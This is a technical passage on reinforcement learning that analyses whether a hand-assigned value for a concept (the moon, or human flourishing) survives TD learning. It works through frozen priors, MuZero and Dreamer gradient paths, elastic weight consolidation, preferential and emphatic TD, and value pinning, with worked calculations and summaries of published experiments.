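For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this method matches exact Bayesian inference if training also penalizes large weights in the trainable part. By their formula, with a single weight and equal variances for prior and noise, the prior's weight in the average prediction is 1/(n + 1) after n observations. If the frozen value is 10 and the true return is 2, the average prediction is 2.8 after nine observations and 2.08 after 99.

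The test environment is a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, but the rightmost state gives a reward of 1, so only an agent that goes right every time ends with a positive total. An agent exploring at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to discover this.

Each agent had 20 ensemble members and up to 500,000 episodes, on grids with N from 5 to 60. One version had no priors, another penalized trainable weights for moving away from their random starting values, and a third had the frozen additive priors. Only the third worked on large grids, where its learning time grew roughly as N³. The penalty made little or no difference.

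In a harder task, the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright by moving a cart. It received a small penalty for moving and a reward only when the pole was upright, balanced and near the center. Only the agents with frozen priors achieved a positive score. When the priors were weak, the agents settled on keeping the cart still. When the priors were strong, they took longer to "wash away", though Osband and colleagues expected the agents to learn the task eventually. The priors also made a large difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next.

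The agents succeeded because the frozen values stopped mattering after enough experience. If engineers locked the value of flourishing in the same way, the agent might seek out forms of flourishing it had never tried and pursue each one less as it became familiar. In the two-feature example, where the moon and the night sky always appear together, an imagined moon without a night sky still scores 10, and an imagined night sky without the moon scores −8.

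The prediction about flourishing is inferred from a different kind of experiment. Osband and colleagues froze random functions, not the value of a meaningful concept, and judged the agents by their scores. They did not report how completely the trainable networks had canceled the priors.

Wahab and colleagues come closer to measuring the cancellation. They show algebraically that the trainable part of such an agent approaches the ordinary value minus the prior. Their method, VBE, trains separate networks on the reward f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′), where f is a frozen random function of states and actions. This is the extra reward that a frozen value creates, but with the opposite sign. The networks should converge to f, and their remaining error serves as an exploration bonus. No theorem guarantees this convergence, but in VBE's experiments the bonuses always shrank to zero, so the networks learned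 to reproduce the frozen functions.

### Joint and separate errors

VBE also keeps the frozen functions out of the agent's main value estimate, which learns from reward alone. The agent adds the bonus only when choosing an action. Wahab and colleagues compared the method with an ensemble like Osband's on the same kind of grid, with all rewards removed. VBE's agent visited every state at every size they tried, including all 1,275 states of a grid with N = 50. The ensemble did so for sizes 30 and 35 but not for larger grids. The agents also differed in how they turned their values into actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the errors separate.

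Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, did isolate it. They start from the rearranged TD error above and describe the extra reward as noise that leaks from the frozen random function g into the agent's forecast of reward. To stop the leak, they divide the critic into g and three trainable parts, each with its own error:

- A base part learns the ordinary value from reward alone.
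- A corrector learns to equal −g in states the agent has visited.
- A third part learns to predict whatever the corrector has not yet canceled in later states, so that this remainder can influence earlier decisions.

Squaring the joint error gives the squares of these three errors plus products of pairs of them. The products let a mistake in one part offset a mistake in another. When w has settled at −8 in the two-feature example, the joint error is zero, even though the learned part predicts −8 for a scene with a reward of 2. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drop the products, so each part has to be right on its own.

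To compare the two kinds of error, they froze the behavior of a partly trained agent and trained only its critic for two million steps, in the pole task and in one where a simulated cheetah runs. In the pole task, the critic with separate errors closely matched the agent's actual returns in familiar states, and its uncertainty was low there and higher elsewhere. The critic with the joint error slightly overestimated the returns and was about equally uncertain everywhere. In the cheetah task, it overestimated them by much more, especially when g changed rapidly from one state to the next. Both critics predicted returns poorly in some unfamiliar states.

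So a deep network does not always cancel a frozen term cleanly, even after two million steps. This is little help in preserving an assigned value, because the remaining effect was a general error in the forecasts rather than a stable preference for anything in particular.

### Keeping the value and passing it on

Two obvious ways to prevent compensation are to lock the correlated weights as well or to train the learned part on its own error. The table shows both methods applied to the moon. Every night brings a return of 2, γ is 0.95, and half of all night skies include the moon unless noted otherwise. The last column gives the value of an unrewarded step that has its own free weight and always leads to a moonlit night. The figures are original calculations.

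| Scheme | Moonlit night | Moonless night | Step before a moonlit night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned value | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Moon locked at 10, joint error | 7 | −3 | 6.65 |
| The same, if every night sky includes the moon | 2 | −8 (never seen) | 1.9 |
| Moon locked at 10 and night sky at 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Moon fixed at 10, learned part has its own error | 12 | 2 | 1.9 |
| The same, with a further part that passes the 10 back | 12 | 2 | 11.4 |

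Locking the night sky's weight as well preserves the full 10. It also makes the preceding step valuable, because a state whose value cannot change passes that value back to the states that lead to it. But the agent can no longer learn that a moonless night is worth 2. The engineer would also have to lock every other feature that helps predict the moon, including combinations of features and the constant term. If the world model later develops a new feature that tracks the moon, that feature's weight starts unlocked and compensation can begin again. If the engineer keeps locking more weights, the result is eventually the global stop that Byrnes considers too crude.

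The alternative is to leave Φ out of the error. The learned part then predicts reward correctly, at 2 for every night, and the agent adds 10 for the moon when it compares plans. Training doesn't push the learned part to offset the 10. Diaz-Bone and colleagues add a corrector because they want their frozen values to disappear from familiar states, so an engineer who wants the values to persist there would omit it.

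Under this scheme, the agent does not learn to value the steps that lead to the moon. It values the walk to the window at only 1.9, the discounted value of the reward of 2. If it plans far enough ahead, it will predict the moon at the end of the walk and count the moon's value of 10, but if it considers only the value of its next step, it will stay with a book worth 5. This is the same as the battery problem in the flourishing plan.

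The designers must also decide whether the learned part should predict the reward the agent would earn if it cared only about reward, or the reward it will earn given that it also pursues the moon. Diaz-Bone and colleagues face the same choice. They maintain two policies, one that maximizes the base value and one that also seeks novelty, and they train the base value on the first because training on the second would distort it. An agent that pursued the moon permanently would need the forecast that takes this pursuit into account, to know how much reward it would lose by following its actual plans.

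An engineer could give value to useful means by keeping something like the third part of Diaz-Bone and colleagues' critic and having it predict future appearances of Φ. The walk to the window would then be worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. But this part adds up Φ over time. If the moon stayed in view indefinitely, the assigned component of the value would grow to 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, so the agent would prefer a long look at the moon to a brief one.

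Mathematically, this is the same as giving the agent an extra reward of Φ(s) at every step. The extra reward no longer cancels, because the agent keeps it when the moon disappears. It can therefore change which behavior is best. The engineer wants this effect, which Ng and colleagues were trying to avoid. The scheme turns the hand-assigned value into a reward that depends on a learned concept, much like the frozen Thought Assessors in Byrnes's 2022 proposal.

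A separate error also protects only the number attached to the concept. The frozen functions in these experiments take the agent's observations as input, whose format stays fixed during training. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave richer learned representations to future work. A value attached to "human flourishing" would depend on a world model that is still learning, in some agents partly from the critic's own errors.

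## MuZero and Dreamer: whether value errors can change the concept itself

The additive critic multiplies a concept's value by its activation, so training can correct a prediction that is too high by lowering either number. Locking the value does not protect the activation. Whether the critic's error can change the activation depends on how the agent's code connects the critic to the world model, which differs between two families of model-based agents, MuZero and Dreamer.

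Deep networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The calculation runs backward from the output, through the critic and into the network that supplies the critic's inputs. A programmer can stop it at those inputs with a "stop-gradient" instruction, which treats them as constants. The critic still learns, but its errors no longer change the network that supplies its inputs.

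### How an error lowers an activation

Suppose V = 10a, where a is the activation of "moon" and the weight of 10 is locked. On a moonlit night a is 1, the return is 2, and the episode ends, so the TD error is −8. If the gradient reaches the world model, the activation changes by

Δa = η δ w

where η is the world model's learning rate and w the locked weight. With η = 0.001, the first update lowers a from 1 to 0.92 and the prediction from 10 to 9.2. After 10 updates a is 0.48, and it settles at 0.2, where the prediction matches the return. The value weight is still 10, but the agent now barely classes a night with the moon in plain view as an instance of "moon".

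Each update removes a fraction ηw² of the error, or a tenth in this case. A higher assigned value therefore makes the concept change faster. Doubling the weight w from 10 to 20 would quadruple the fraction to 0.4.

The same rule can also raise the activation where it should be zero. If reading a book brings a return of 5 and the critic has no other feature for books, the positive error pushes "moon" up to 0.5 during reading, provided the feature can respond to books. The feature would then respond more strongly to a book than to the moon, and would have become a reward forecast divided by 10.

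In the earlier two-feature example, the unlocked weight for "night sky" absorbed the whole error. If the moon's activation can also change, with the same learning rate as that weight, it absorbs about 99% of the correction. This is because changing the activation affects the prediction ten times as much as changing the weight by the same amount, and the activation also receives ten times the gradient. The activation ends at 0.21 and the night sky's weight at only −0.08.

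Removing the lock on the weight makes surprisingly little difference when "moon" is the only feature and its weight and activation both learn in very small steps. The weight hardly moves, ending at 9.95, while the activation ends at 0.20.

These original calculations treat the activation as a number that training can change freely, but in a real network it depends on many parameters that also serve other purposes. Some training methods also make the updates more equal in size. If the activation and the night sky's weight always moved by equal amounts, they would end at 0.27 and −0.73.

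### MuZero trains its model on value

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned board games and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules. One network turns the observation, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and predicts a value and a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible next actions. Before each move, the agent uses these networks to search through possible sequences of actions.

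MuZero trains by taking a stretch of past play and running its model forward five steps, using the actions it really took. At each step, the code compares the predicted reward, value and policy with targets. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari, it combines the next several rewards with the search's estimate of what comes after them. Training adjusts all parameters together, so a value error at the fifth step can change both the network that predicted that state and the one that encoded the original image.

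MuZero's training does not require a hidden state to resemble the true situation or to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model can use its capacity for whatever helps with planning. It creates two problems for a hand-assigned value. MuZero may never form a recognizable concept of the moon if the moon has no bearing on reward. If it does form one, training preserves the concept only insofar as it helps predict rewards, values and actions. This conclusion rests on the training rule alone, because the MuZero experiments measured playing strength and did not track any concept.

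### Dreamer mostly separates the two

Dreamer agents learn a world model from recorded experience, then train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic on sequences that the model generates. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes the original version, in which the world model stays fixed while the agent learns behavior. Gradients pass through the model to measure how the actor's actions affect later value, but they don't change the model's parameters.

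*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) keeps this separation in DreamerV2 and states that actor and value gradients do not affect the model's representations. The world model learns by reconstructing images and by predicting rewards, episode ends and its own next state. In the moon example, *a* would stay at 1, and the error of −8 would either persist or move into the critic's unlocked weights.

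Reward can still influence the concept in two ways. First, the world model is trained to predict reward, so errors in that prediction shape its representations. If an engineer turned the assigned value into an extra reward and locked it into the reward predictor, the moon concept would be as exposed to change in DreamerV2 as it is in MuZero. Keeping the extra reward outside the trained predictor would avoid this. Second, the actor gathers the experience from which the world model learns. An agent that values the moon highly will collect more views of it, and a stop-gradient doesn't prevent this.

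DreamerV3 partly reopened the direct route from value errors to the world model's representation. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) train the critic on imagined sequences with a weight of 1 and on replayed real experience with a weight of 0.3. They added the replay term to improve value prediction where rewards are hard to predict. PyTorch's documentation page *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* states that this term also trains the representation if gradients can pass through its input features, and the page for *DreamerV3ValueLoss* confirms that they can.

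Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and stopped either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping its representations. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that has to reconstruct the moon must keep information about it. But reconstruction protects that information better than it protects the particular activation that carries the value, because the decoder can learn too. If the moon's activation falls from 1 to 0.2, the decoder can learn to multiply it by five and draw the same moon. The model could also move the information to a new feature to which the locked weight does not apply.

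The figures for V = 10a do not transfer directly to DreamerV3. Its critic is a three-layer network, which need not store the moon's value in any single weight. The critic also predicts probabilities for a range of returns, using a loss designed so that the size of the gradient does not depend on the size of the return.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) pretrains three Dreamer variants without the replay term, then turns it back on for supervised training and online adaptation, with the same weight of 0.3. The losses on imagined sequences never update the world model. An engineer could use this switch as a gate by letting the moon concept form during pretraining, assigning its value, and then leaving the replay term off.

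Another successor, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), would need such a gate even more, because it drops image reconstruction and trains the model to predict its own next internal representation. If value errors could reach such a model, they might lower the moon's activation in both the prediction and its target, and the model's own loss would then do little to correct the change.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) has the strictest separation between value learning and the world model. It trains on 2,541 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play. The world model first learns to predict video, then learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for various tasks while continuing to train on video prediction. In the last phase, reinforcement learning updates only two small networks on top, one for the policy and one for value, while the large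 network underneath stays frozen. The agent never plays the game during training, so its values can't influence the data either. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* from recordings alone, which it did in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

An engineer could look for a concept in Dreamer 4 just before the last training phase, write its value into the critic and rely on the activation to stay the same. But the world model then stops learning, which Byrnes rules out for a capable agent. Hafner and colleagues mention that updating the whole network in this phase brings small additional benefits. Training must then keep applying the losses for video prediction, reward and the original policy to preserve what the network had learned to do, but none of these losses specifically protects the activation of one concept.

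| Agent | Can the critic's error change the world model? | Other task errors that can |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes, through up to five predicted steps | Reward and policy |
| DreamerV2 | No | Reward |
| DreamerV3 | Yes, but only from replayed experience | Reward |
| Dreamer 4 | No, unless the whole network is trained in the last phase | Reward and policy, before the last phase |

### Features that adapt to fixed weights

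No experiment on these agents has locked a value and tested whether the concept changes, but researchers have studied networks that learn with their last layer fixed. In *Fix your classifier* (2018), Elad Hoffer and colleagues fixed the final layer of image classifiers before training, apart from one overall scale factor, and found little or no loss of accuracy on most tasks. The earlier layers learned features that suited the fixed weights.

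In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) derived the general form of the moon example's rule for TD learning, in which a feature changes in proportion to the TD error times the feature's weight. They point out that when rewards are rare, an ordinary critic may shrink its weights toward zero, and the features then almost stop changing. A locked weight of 10 cannot shrink, so TD errors can keep changing the moon's activation.

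Lyle and Rowland also analyzed a network that makes many value predictions from the same features, each through random weights that never change. In the limit of infinitely many predictions, the features shrink toward zero under one scaling of the weights and learning rate. Under another, their formula implies that every feature ends up as a random multiple of the ordinary value function, whatever it represented at the start. In experiments with fixed weights and many more predictions than features, the representations behaved as the theory predicted, but they developed differently when the weights were also trained.

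Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, trained weights and features together. They proved that if the environment is reversible, meaning that the agent moves between any two states equally often in each direction, the value error keeps falling until the weights and features stop changing. In simulations of 100 random environments, most of which probably lacked this property, the error still tended to fall, though not at every step.

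Their equations also cover a locked weight if the weights' learning rate is zero. Suppose the critic has a single feature, which training can adjust independently in every state. The prediction then converges to the ordinary value, whatever nonzero weight the engineer chose, and this does not require reversibility. This derivation is original, and it describes the worst case, because real features share parameters across states and are also used for other predictions.

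Tang and Munos show where this can lead with a representation whose only feature is the value function. Its predictions are perfect, but it contains no general information about how the environment works. A "moon" feature with a locked weight of 10 has the same problem if it comes to equal a tenth of the expected reward.

Hoffer and colleagues fixed their final layer before training, when the features did not yet represent anything, so the features could adapt without losing a meaning. The labels then determined what each output should mean. When an engineer locks the moon's value, the feature already represents the moon, and the training target comes from the reward function that the engineer wanted to override. If the feature adapted around the locked value, as a classifier's features adapt around a fixed layer to preserve accuracy, it would stop representing the moon.

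An established concept may also be harder to change than a random starting feature. If the world model uses "moon" to predict how bright the night will be, lowering its activation makes those predictions worse until other parts of the model adjust. The studies of fixed layers don't measure this resistance, because their features had no such role at the start. An engineer could measure it by locking a value in DreamerV3, training with and without the replay term, and comparing how strongly the same test images activate the concept.

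A concept's value could still go stale even if all value gradients were blocked, because the concepts in a world model such as DreamerV2's can change as the model learns to predict better.

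## Partial protection: elastic weight consolidation and preferential temporal-difference learning

Several published rules fall between locking a value permanently and letting ordinary learning revise it freely. Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight change but pulls the important ones back toward stored numbers. Preferential temporal-difference learning reduces or blocks updates in chosen states. Both were designed for other problems, the first for networks that lose old skills and the second for agents that cannot always tell where they are.

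### Elastic weight consolidation

When a neural network learns one task and then another, training on the second often overwrites weights that the first one needed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy. After the network has learned task A, EWC stores its weights θ* and estimates how important each one is. While learning task B, the network then minimizes

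L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimate importance from the Fisher information, which approximates how sharply the error on task A would rise if only that weight moved. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

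In a test on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, EWC varied the strength of its penalty from weight to weight, which let the network learn a new task and retain the old one. An equally strong penalty on every weight preserved much of the old skill but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task.

For the reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers drew ten Atari games from a pool of 19 that a standard agent could master separately. A single network played them in long blocks, in random order, and returned to each game several times. At regular intervals, the researchers tested it on all ten games with learning turned off. A score of 0 on a game meant random play and 1 meant human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. They ran the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds per set. Without the penalty, the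 network never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned many of the games, although its total fell short of what ten separate networks would have scored.

Besides the penalty, the agent relied on a program that recognized which game was on the screen, and on a separate memory of recent play and a few reserved parameters for each game. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) therefore count the result as evidence that an agent can retain skills under these conditions, but not that it can balance old and new learning indefinitely.

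Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a weakness in their importance estimates. They added noise to a trained network only in directions estimated to be irrelevant. This damaged play as much as noise that merely avoided the most important weights, although it should have been harmless. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) attributes such underestimates to gradients that vanish once a network has learned a task well. It also finds that a variant, Memory Aware Synapses, has the opposite fault of protecting weights that do not matter.

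### The penalty applied to a hand-assigned value

Suppose an engineer sets the moon's value to 10 and stores that number as the anchor. Sightings bring a return of 2, the moon is the only active concept, and its importance is 1. The learning error pulls the weight toward 2 and the penalty pulls it toward 10. The two forces balance at

w = (2 + 10λ)/(1 + λ)

which is 6 for λ = 1 and 8 for λ = 3. A gate that passes a tenth of every update would only delay the fall to 2, whereas the penalty changes where the value ends up. If reading a book is worth 5, the agent goes on preferring the moon as long as λ exceeds 0.6.

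No finite penalty keeps the value at the full 10. Holding it at 9.9 would require a λ of 79. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the updates overshoot by more each time once λ passes 19, so the engineer would also have to lower the learning rate. The figures for the moon in this section are original calculations.

The importance is harder to set than the strength because EWC estimates it from the data of an earlier task, and no earlier task taught the agent that the moon is worth 10. Moving the weight away from 10 would improve the critic's predictions on past data. In an additive critic, the Fisher importance of a weight is the average squared activation of its concept, so it measures how common the moon was, regardless of how much the engineer cares about it.

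Suppose the moon was fully active in one past state out of 100, which gives an importance of 0.01. After the edit, the agent seeks out the moon and sees it half the time. With λ = 1, the value settles at about 2.2 instead of 6, because the agent's new behavior produces many more corrections than one would predict from the old data. Someone has to choose the importance by hand, and that choice determines how far reward can change the value.

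*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) is a more suitable starting point because it derives the penalty from a prior decision about which learned behavior new training should leave unchanged. For the moon, an engineer could choose to preserve the critic's total score for a set of recorded moonlit scenes. If the penalty applied only to changes in the moon's weight, training could still cancel the moon's value through "night sky", as it can when the weight is locked. A sufficiently strong penalty on changes to the total score would prevent this.

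Preserving scores for recorded scenes also helps when the world model changes. If the engineer stores the original images, the updated model can process them again, and training can attach the value to whatever features now represent the moon. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), for example, uses a related method to preserve learned values, combining rehearsal of stored data with a penalty on changes in the value function. But the recordings, like Byrnes's labeled videos, cover only situations that existed when somebody made them. This is a serious limitation for "human flourishing", though a modest one for the moon.

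### Continual reinforcement learning by late 2026

Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning while their tasks or surroundings change. EWC has become a standard baseline in this field. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses it as a baseline and signals to it when each task ends, so that it can store the weights then. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a continually learning agent should have, including stability, the ability to revise what it has learned, and limits on memory and computation. They know of no published agent that has shown all ten together.

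Protection makes new learning harder, but estimates of how much harder vary. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on image tasks and slowed new learning slightly. New learning becomes harder as tasks accumulate. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, for a network of fixed size, the share of new information EWC adds falls in inverse proportion to the number of tasks so far. The moon's weight behaves similarly. If four earlier tasks each contribute a penalty of strength 1 toward 10, a new target of 2 brings the weight down only to 8.4.

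Some recent agents forget little even without protection. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train large pretrained robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, on one task after another. With plain training, the models lost less than 2% on earlier tasks, and adding EWC or either of two other protective methods made them learn new tasks noticeably less well. The result may not extend to other kinds of training, since *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when similar models learn from demonstrations on physical robots.

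Low forgetting in such experiments is weak evidence that a method would protect a hand-assigned value. Training on a new task may leave an old skill intact only because the new rewards are unrelated to it, whereas the moon's value of 10 conflicts with reward every time the agent sees the moon. Researchers in this field also judge a method by whether the agent earns more reward or completes more tasks, so a method that preserved a value against the evidence of reward would look like a failure.

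Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied the critic directly, using a simulated robot arm and ten manipulation tasks. They trained an agent on two tasks in sequence, for all 100 ordered pairs, including the ten that repeat the same task. They scored how much the first task helped with the second, where 0 means no difference from an agent that starts from scratch and 1 means perfect performance from the first step.

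When the second agent inherited the critic's weights and could change them all, the average score was 0.20, a larger benefit than inheriting the actor gave. When it could train only the critic's last layer, the average was −1.29, and the score was negative for every pair of tasks, even when the two tasks were the same. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers inflated the critic's errors and so interfered with the actor's training too.

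This experiment froze features and let the final value weights learn, the reverse of locking the moon's value. It is relevant to the proposal to freeze the concept as well as its value, because the features a critic has learned by the end of one task may be a poor basis for predicting value early in the next, when the agent still performs poorly. But these features came from a small critic trained on a single task, and a broad world model might provide better ones.

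A softer restriction did not help either. Wołczyk and colleagues took three methods for protecting the actor and added a penalty on changes to the critic, at strengths from 10⁻¹⁰ to 100. Very weak penalties made no difference, and penalties above some threshold reduced performance. With a method that trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, for example, average success dropped from 0.82 to 0.77 at a strength of 0.001 and fell further at higher strengths. They tentatively suggest that TD learning is very sensitive to the bias such a penalty introduces, because each estimate becomes a target for others. Assigning a value by hand also introduces this kind of bias, but deliberately.

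Their results for whole agents are more favorable to hard locks. On a sequence of 20 tasks, plain training ended with an average success rate of 0.05, EWC with 0.60, and PackNet with 0.80. PackNet freezes the weights that each task needs most and leaves the rest for later tasks. EWC also learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, though this slowdown disappeared when the agent began each task by exploring with its best earlier policy. As Meinert and colleagues point out, PackNet is stable because its frozen weights can't be revised later, and each task uses up more of the network.

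Newer robot experiments also support keeping the critic but letting it change. In *ACCRUE* (2026), resetting the critic at each stage of training caused modestly more forgetting and slower learning. Training it on replayed experience from old tasks also caused more forgetting. The robots retained more when the actor and critic received fixed visual features instead of features that changed at each stage, but that comparison also replaced the network that produced the features, so it does not isolate the effect of changing features.

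*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) splits the value function into the sum of a permanent part that learns slowly and a transient part that learns quickly and fades or resets. In a survival game with 22 achievements, an agent using this method reached a return of 15 within 150 million steps, while a strong conventional agent needed more than 200 million. Adding EWC to the conventional agent made no difference to its performance.

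Storing the moon's value in the slow, permanent part would not preserve it. *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that the transient part learns exactly what the permanent part lacks. The total therefore returns to the ordinary value, as it does with a locked term. The permanent part then moves toward that total, so even the stored 10 would fade.

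### Preferential and emphatic TD as gates on states

The rules described so far restrict parameters. Preferential TD learning restricts updates by state. Anand and Precup (2021), in *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning*, give each state a preference β(s) between 0 and 1 and use it twice. It first determines the target for the state the agent is in:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[β(sₜ₊₁)V(sₜ₊₁) + (1 − β(sₜ₊₁))Gₜ₊₁]

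It then scales the update:

Δwᵢ = α β(sₜ)[Gₜ − V(sₜ)] fᵢ(sₜ)

A state with a preference of 1 receives full updates, and its value is used to update earlier states. If the preference is 0, the state's value is never updated and is also left out of the targets for earlier states, which use the rewards and values that come afterward. Anand and Precup leave it out because a value that is never updated would probably be wrong, and using it would spread the error to the values of earlier states.

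Anand and Precup wanted to help agents that cannot always identify their current state. In one test, the agent chooses between two corridors, one ending in a reward of 2 and the other in −1. Inside the corridors, its features are only random noise. Standard TD methods kept updating there, which disturbed the values of states the agent could recognize, and the errors grew with corridor length. Preferential TD, with β = 0 in the corridors, avoided most of this damage. In grid worlds where the agent could not recognize some squares, it had the lowest error or tied for the lowest at every size tested. Anand and Precup also proved that its expected updates converge for an additive critic. All of these tests measured predictions under a fixed policy, so they do not show how an agent would act while using the rule.

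The double use of β is a problem for a hand-assigned value. The engineer needs a low preference to stop reward from changing the moon's value, but a high one for earlier states to learn from that value.

Emphatic TD, which Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, introduced, separates these choices but does not freeze a state either. The user gives each state an interest i(s), which expresses how much an accurate value matters there. In the simplest case, where the agent learns about its own behavior and each target relies fully on the next state's value, the algorithm multiplies each update by

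Fₜ = i(sₜ) + γFₜ₋₁

Suppose the agent climbs some stairs, reaches a door and steps onto a balcony, where it sees the moon. The interest is 1 for the stairs and the door and 0 for the balcony, and γ = 0.9. The multipliers are 1 for the stairs, 1.9 for the door, and 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 for the balcony. The agent therefore learns the balcony's value faster than it would under ordinary TD, even though the balcony's interest is 0. Sutton and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the algorithm to update each state in proportion to how much it uses that state's value to update others. Another setting can reduce the balcony's multiplier to zero, but then, as in preferential TD, the agent no longer uses the balcony's value to update the door's.

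Their reason applies to hand-assigned values. Suppose the moon first appears half hidden by trees, with an activation of 0.5, and then comes into full view, with an activation of 1. An engineer blocks updates in full view but still updates the moon's weight in the half-hidden scene, using the discounted value of the full view as the target. If the weight w is 10, the half-hidden scene has a value of 5 and a target of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the weight rises, which also raises the target. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the weight grows by 2.25% per sighting and passes 90 after 100 sightings. Ordinary learning would correct this in full view, when the predicted reward fails to arrive, but the gate blocks that correction. Locking the weight would prevent the runaway growth, as would ignoring the full view's value, as preferential TD does.

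Gates on states have one advantage over gates on parameters. With a preference of 0 on every moonlit night, no weight active on those nights can learn to cancel the moon's value. In the earlier example where every night brings a return of 2, "night sky" then learns only from moonless nights and settles at 2. A moonlit night scores 12 and a moonless one 2. These scores are the same as when the learned part of the critic had its own error. However, the agent cannot correct its estimate of anything else it meets on a moonlit night. If "cold" has acquired a value of −5 elsewhere, it also lowers the score of a cold moonlit night by 5, whether or not this is accurate.

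### Pinning a state's value

Pinning means holding a state's value at a chosen number while earlier states keep learning from it. If the balcony is pinned at 10 and there is no reward on the way, the door learns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the stairs learn 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The table compares pinning with the other rules for an agent that stores a separate value for each state and receives a reward of 2 when it leaves the balcony, which ends the episode.

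| Rule for the balcony, which starts at 10 | Stairs | Door | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD learning | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Preferential TD, preference 0 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Emphatic TD, interest 0 (simplest case) | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Pinned at 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Under preferential TD, the balcony keeps its value of 10, but an agent at the bottom of the stairs learns no reason to climb them and would have to look two steps ahead to find the 10. Pinning the balcony's value gives the whole route a value. Unlike a locked term in the critic, pinning succeeds because the agent never registers the loss of that value when it leaves the balcony. The agent learns values for the stairs and the door as if the episode ended at the balcony with a reward of 10.

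Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar device to help agents plan. They give the agent a subtask, such as collecting as much reward as possible and stopping where feature i is strong. To score the stopping point, they replace the feature's learned weight wᵢ with a fixed bonus weight bᵢ:

z(s) = V(s) − wᵢfᵢ(s) + bᵢfᵢ(s)

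If the main critic values the moon at 2 and the bonus weight is 10, a scene containing only the moon is worth 2 for the main task and 10 as an end to the subtask. The subtask uses the 10 to update its values for earlier states. This method does not discount the bonus on the final step, so the subtask value would become 10 for the door and 9 for the stairs. The main value function keeps learning from reward and never includes the bonus.

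In one example, the agent had to get from one room to another through a hallway, and a field of penalties lay on the direct path. Sutton and colleagues set the bonus weight for the hallway to 1, and the agent learned a route to the hallway that went around the field. Planning with single steps eventually found the best overall route, but planning with this skill found it much faster.

So the agent learned from the pinned value how to reach the hallway, but its final preferences did not change. An engineer could use the same method to make an agent good at finding the moon, but the main critic would still determine whether finding it was worthwhile. To make the agent want the moon, the engineer would have to make it use the pinned value when choosing between plans. Sutton and colleagues also take the bonus weight from the highest values that the learned weight has reached, so it comes from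 experience, unlike a hand-assigned value.

Pinning also hides what happens after the pinned state. Suppose that staying on the balcony makes the agent miss the last train, with a penalty of 20. The door's learned value is still 9, because the balcony's pinned value doesn't change to reflect the penalty. Preferential TD would pass the penalty back, giving the door a value of 0.9 × (−20) = −18. An agent that plans well past the balcony might foresee the missed train, but its learned habits would still lead it to the balcony.

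### What can open a gate

The condition that opens a gate can depend on the parameter, the state, a trusted event, or a sign that the concept has changed.

| The gate depends on | What it can protect | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Chosen weights, fully or by a penalty | Other weights compensate; the concept moves to new weights; the importance is wrong |
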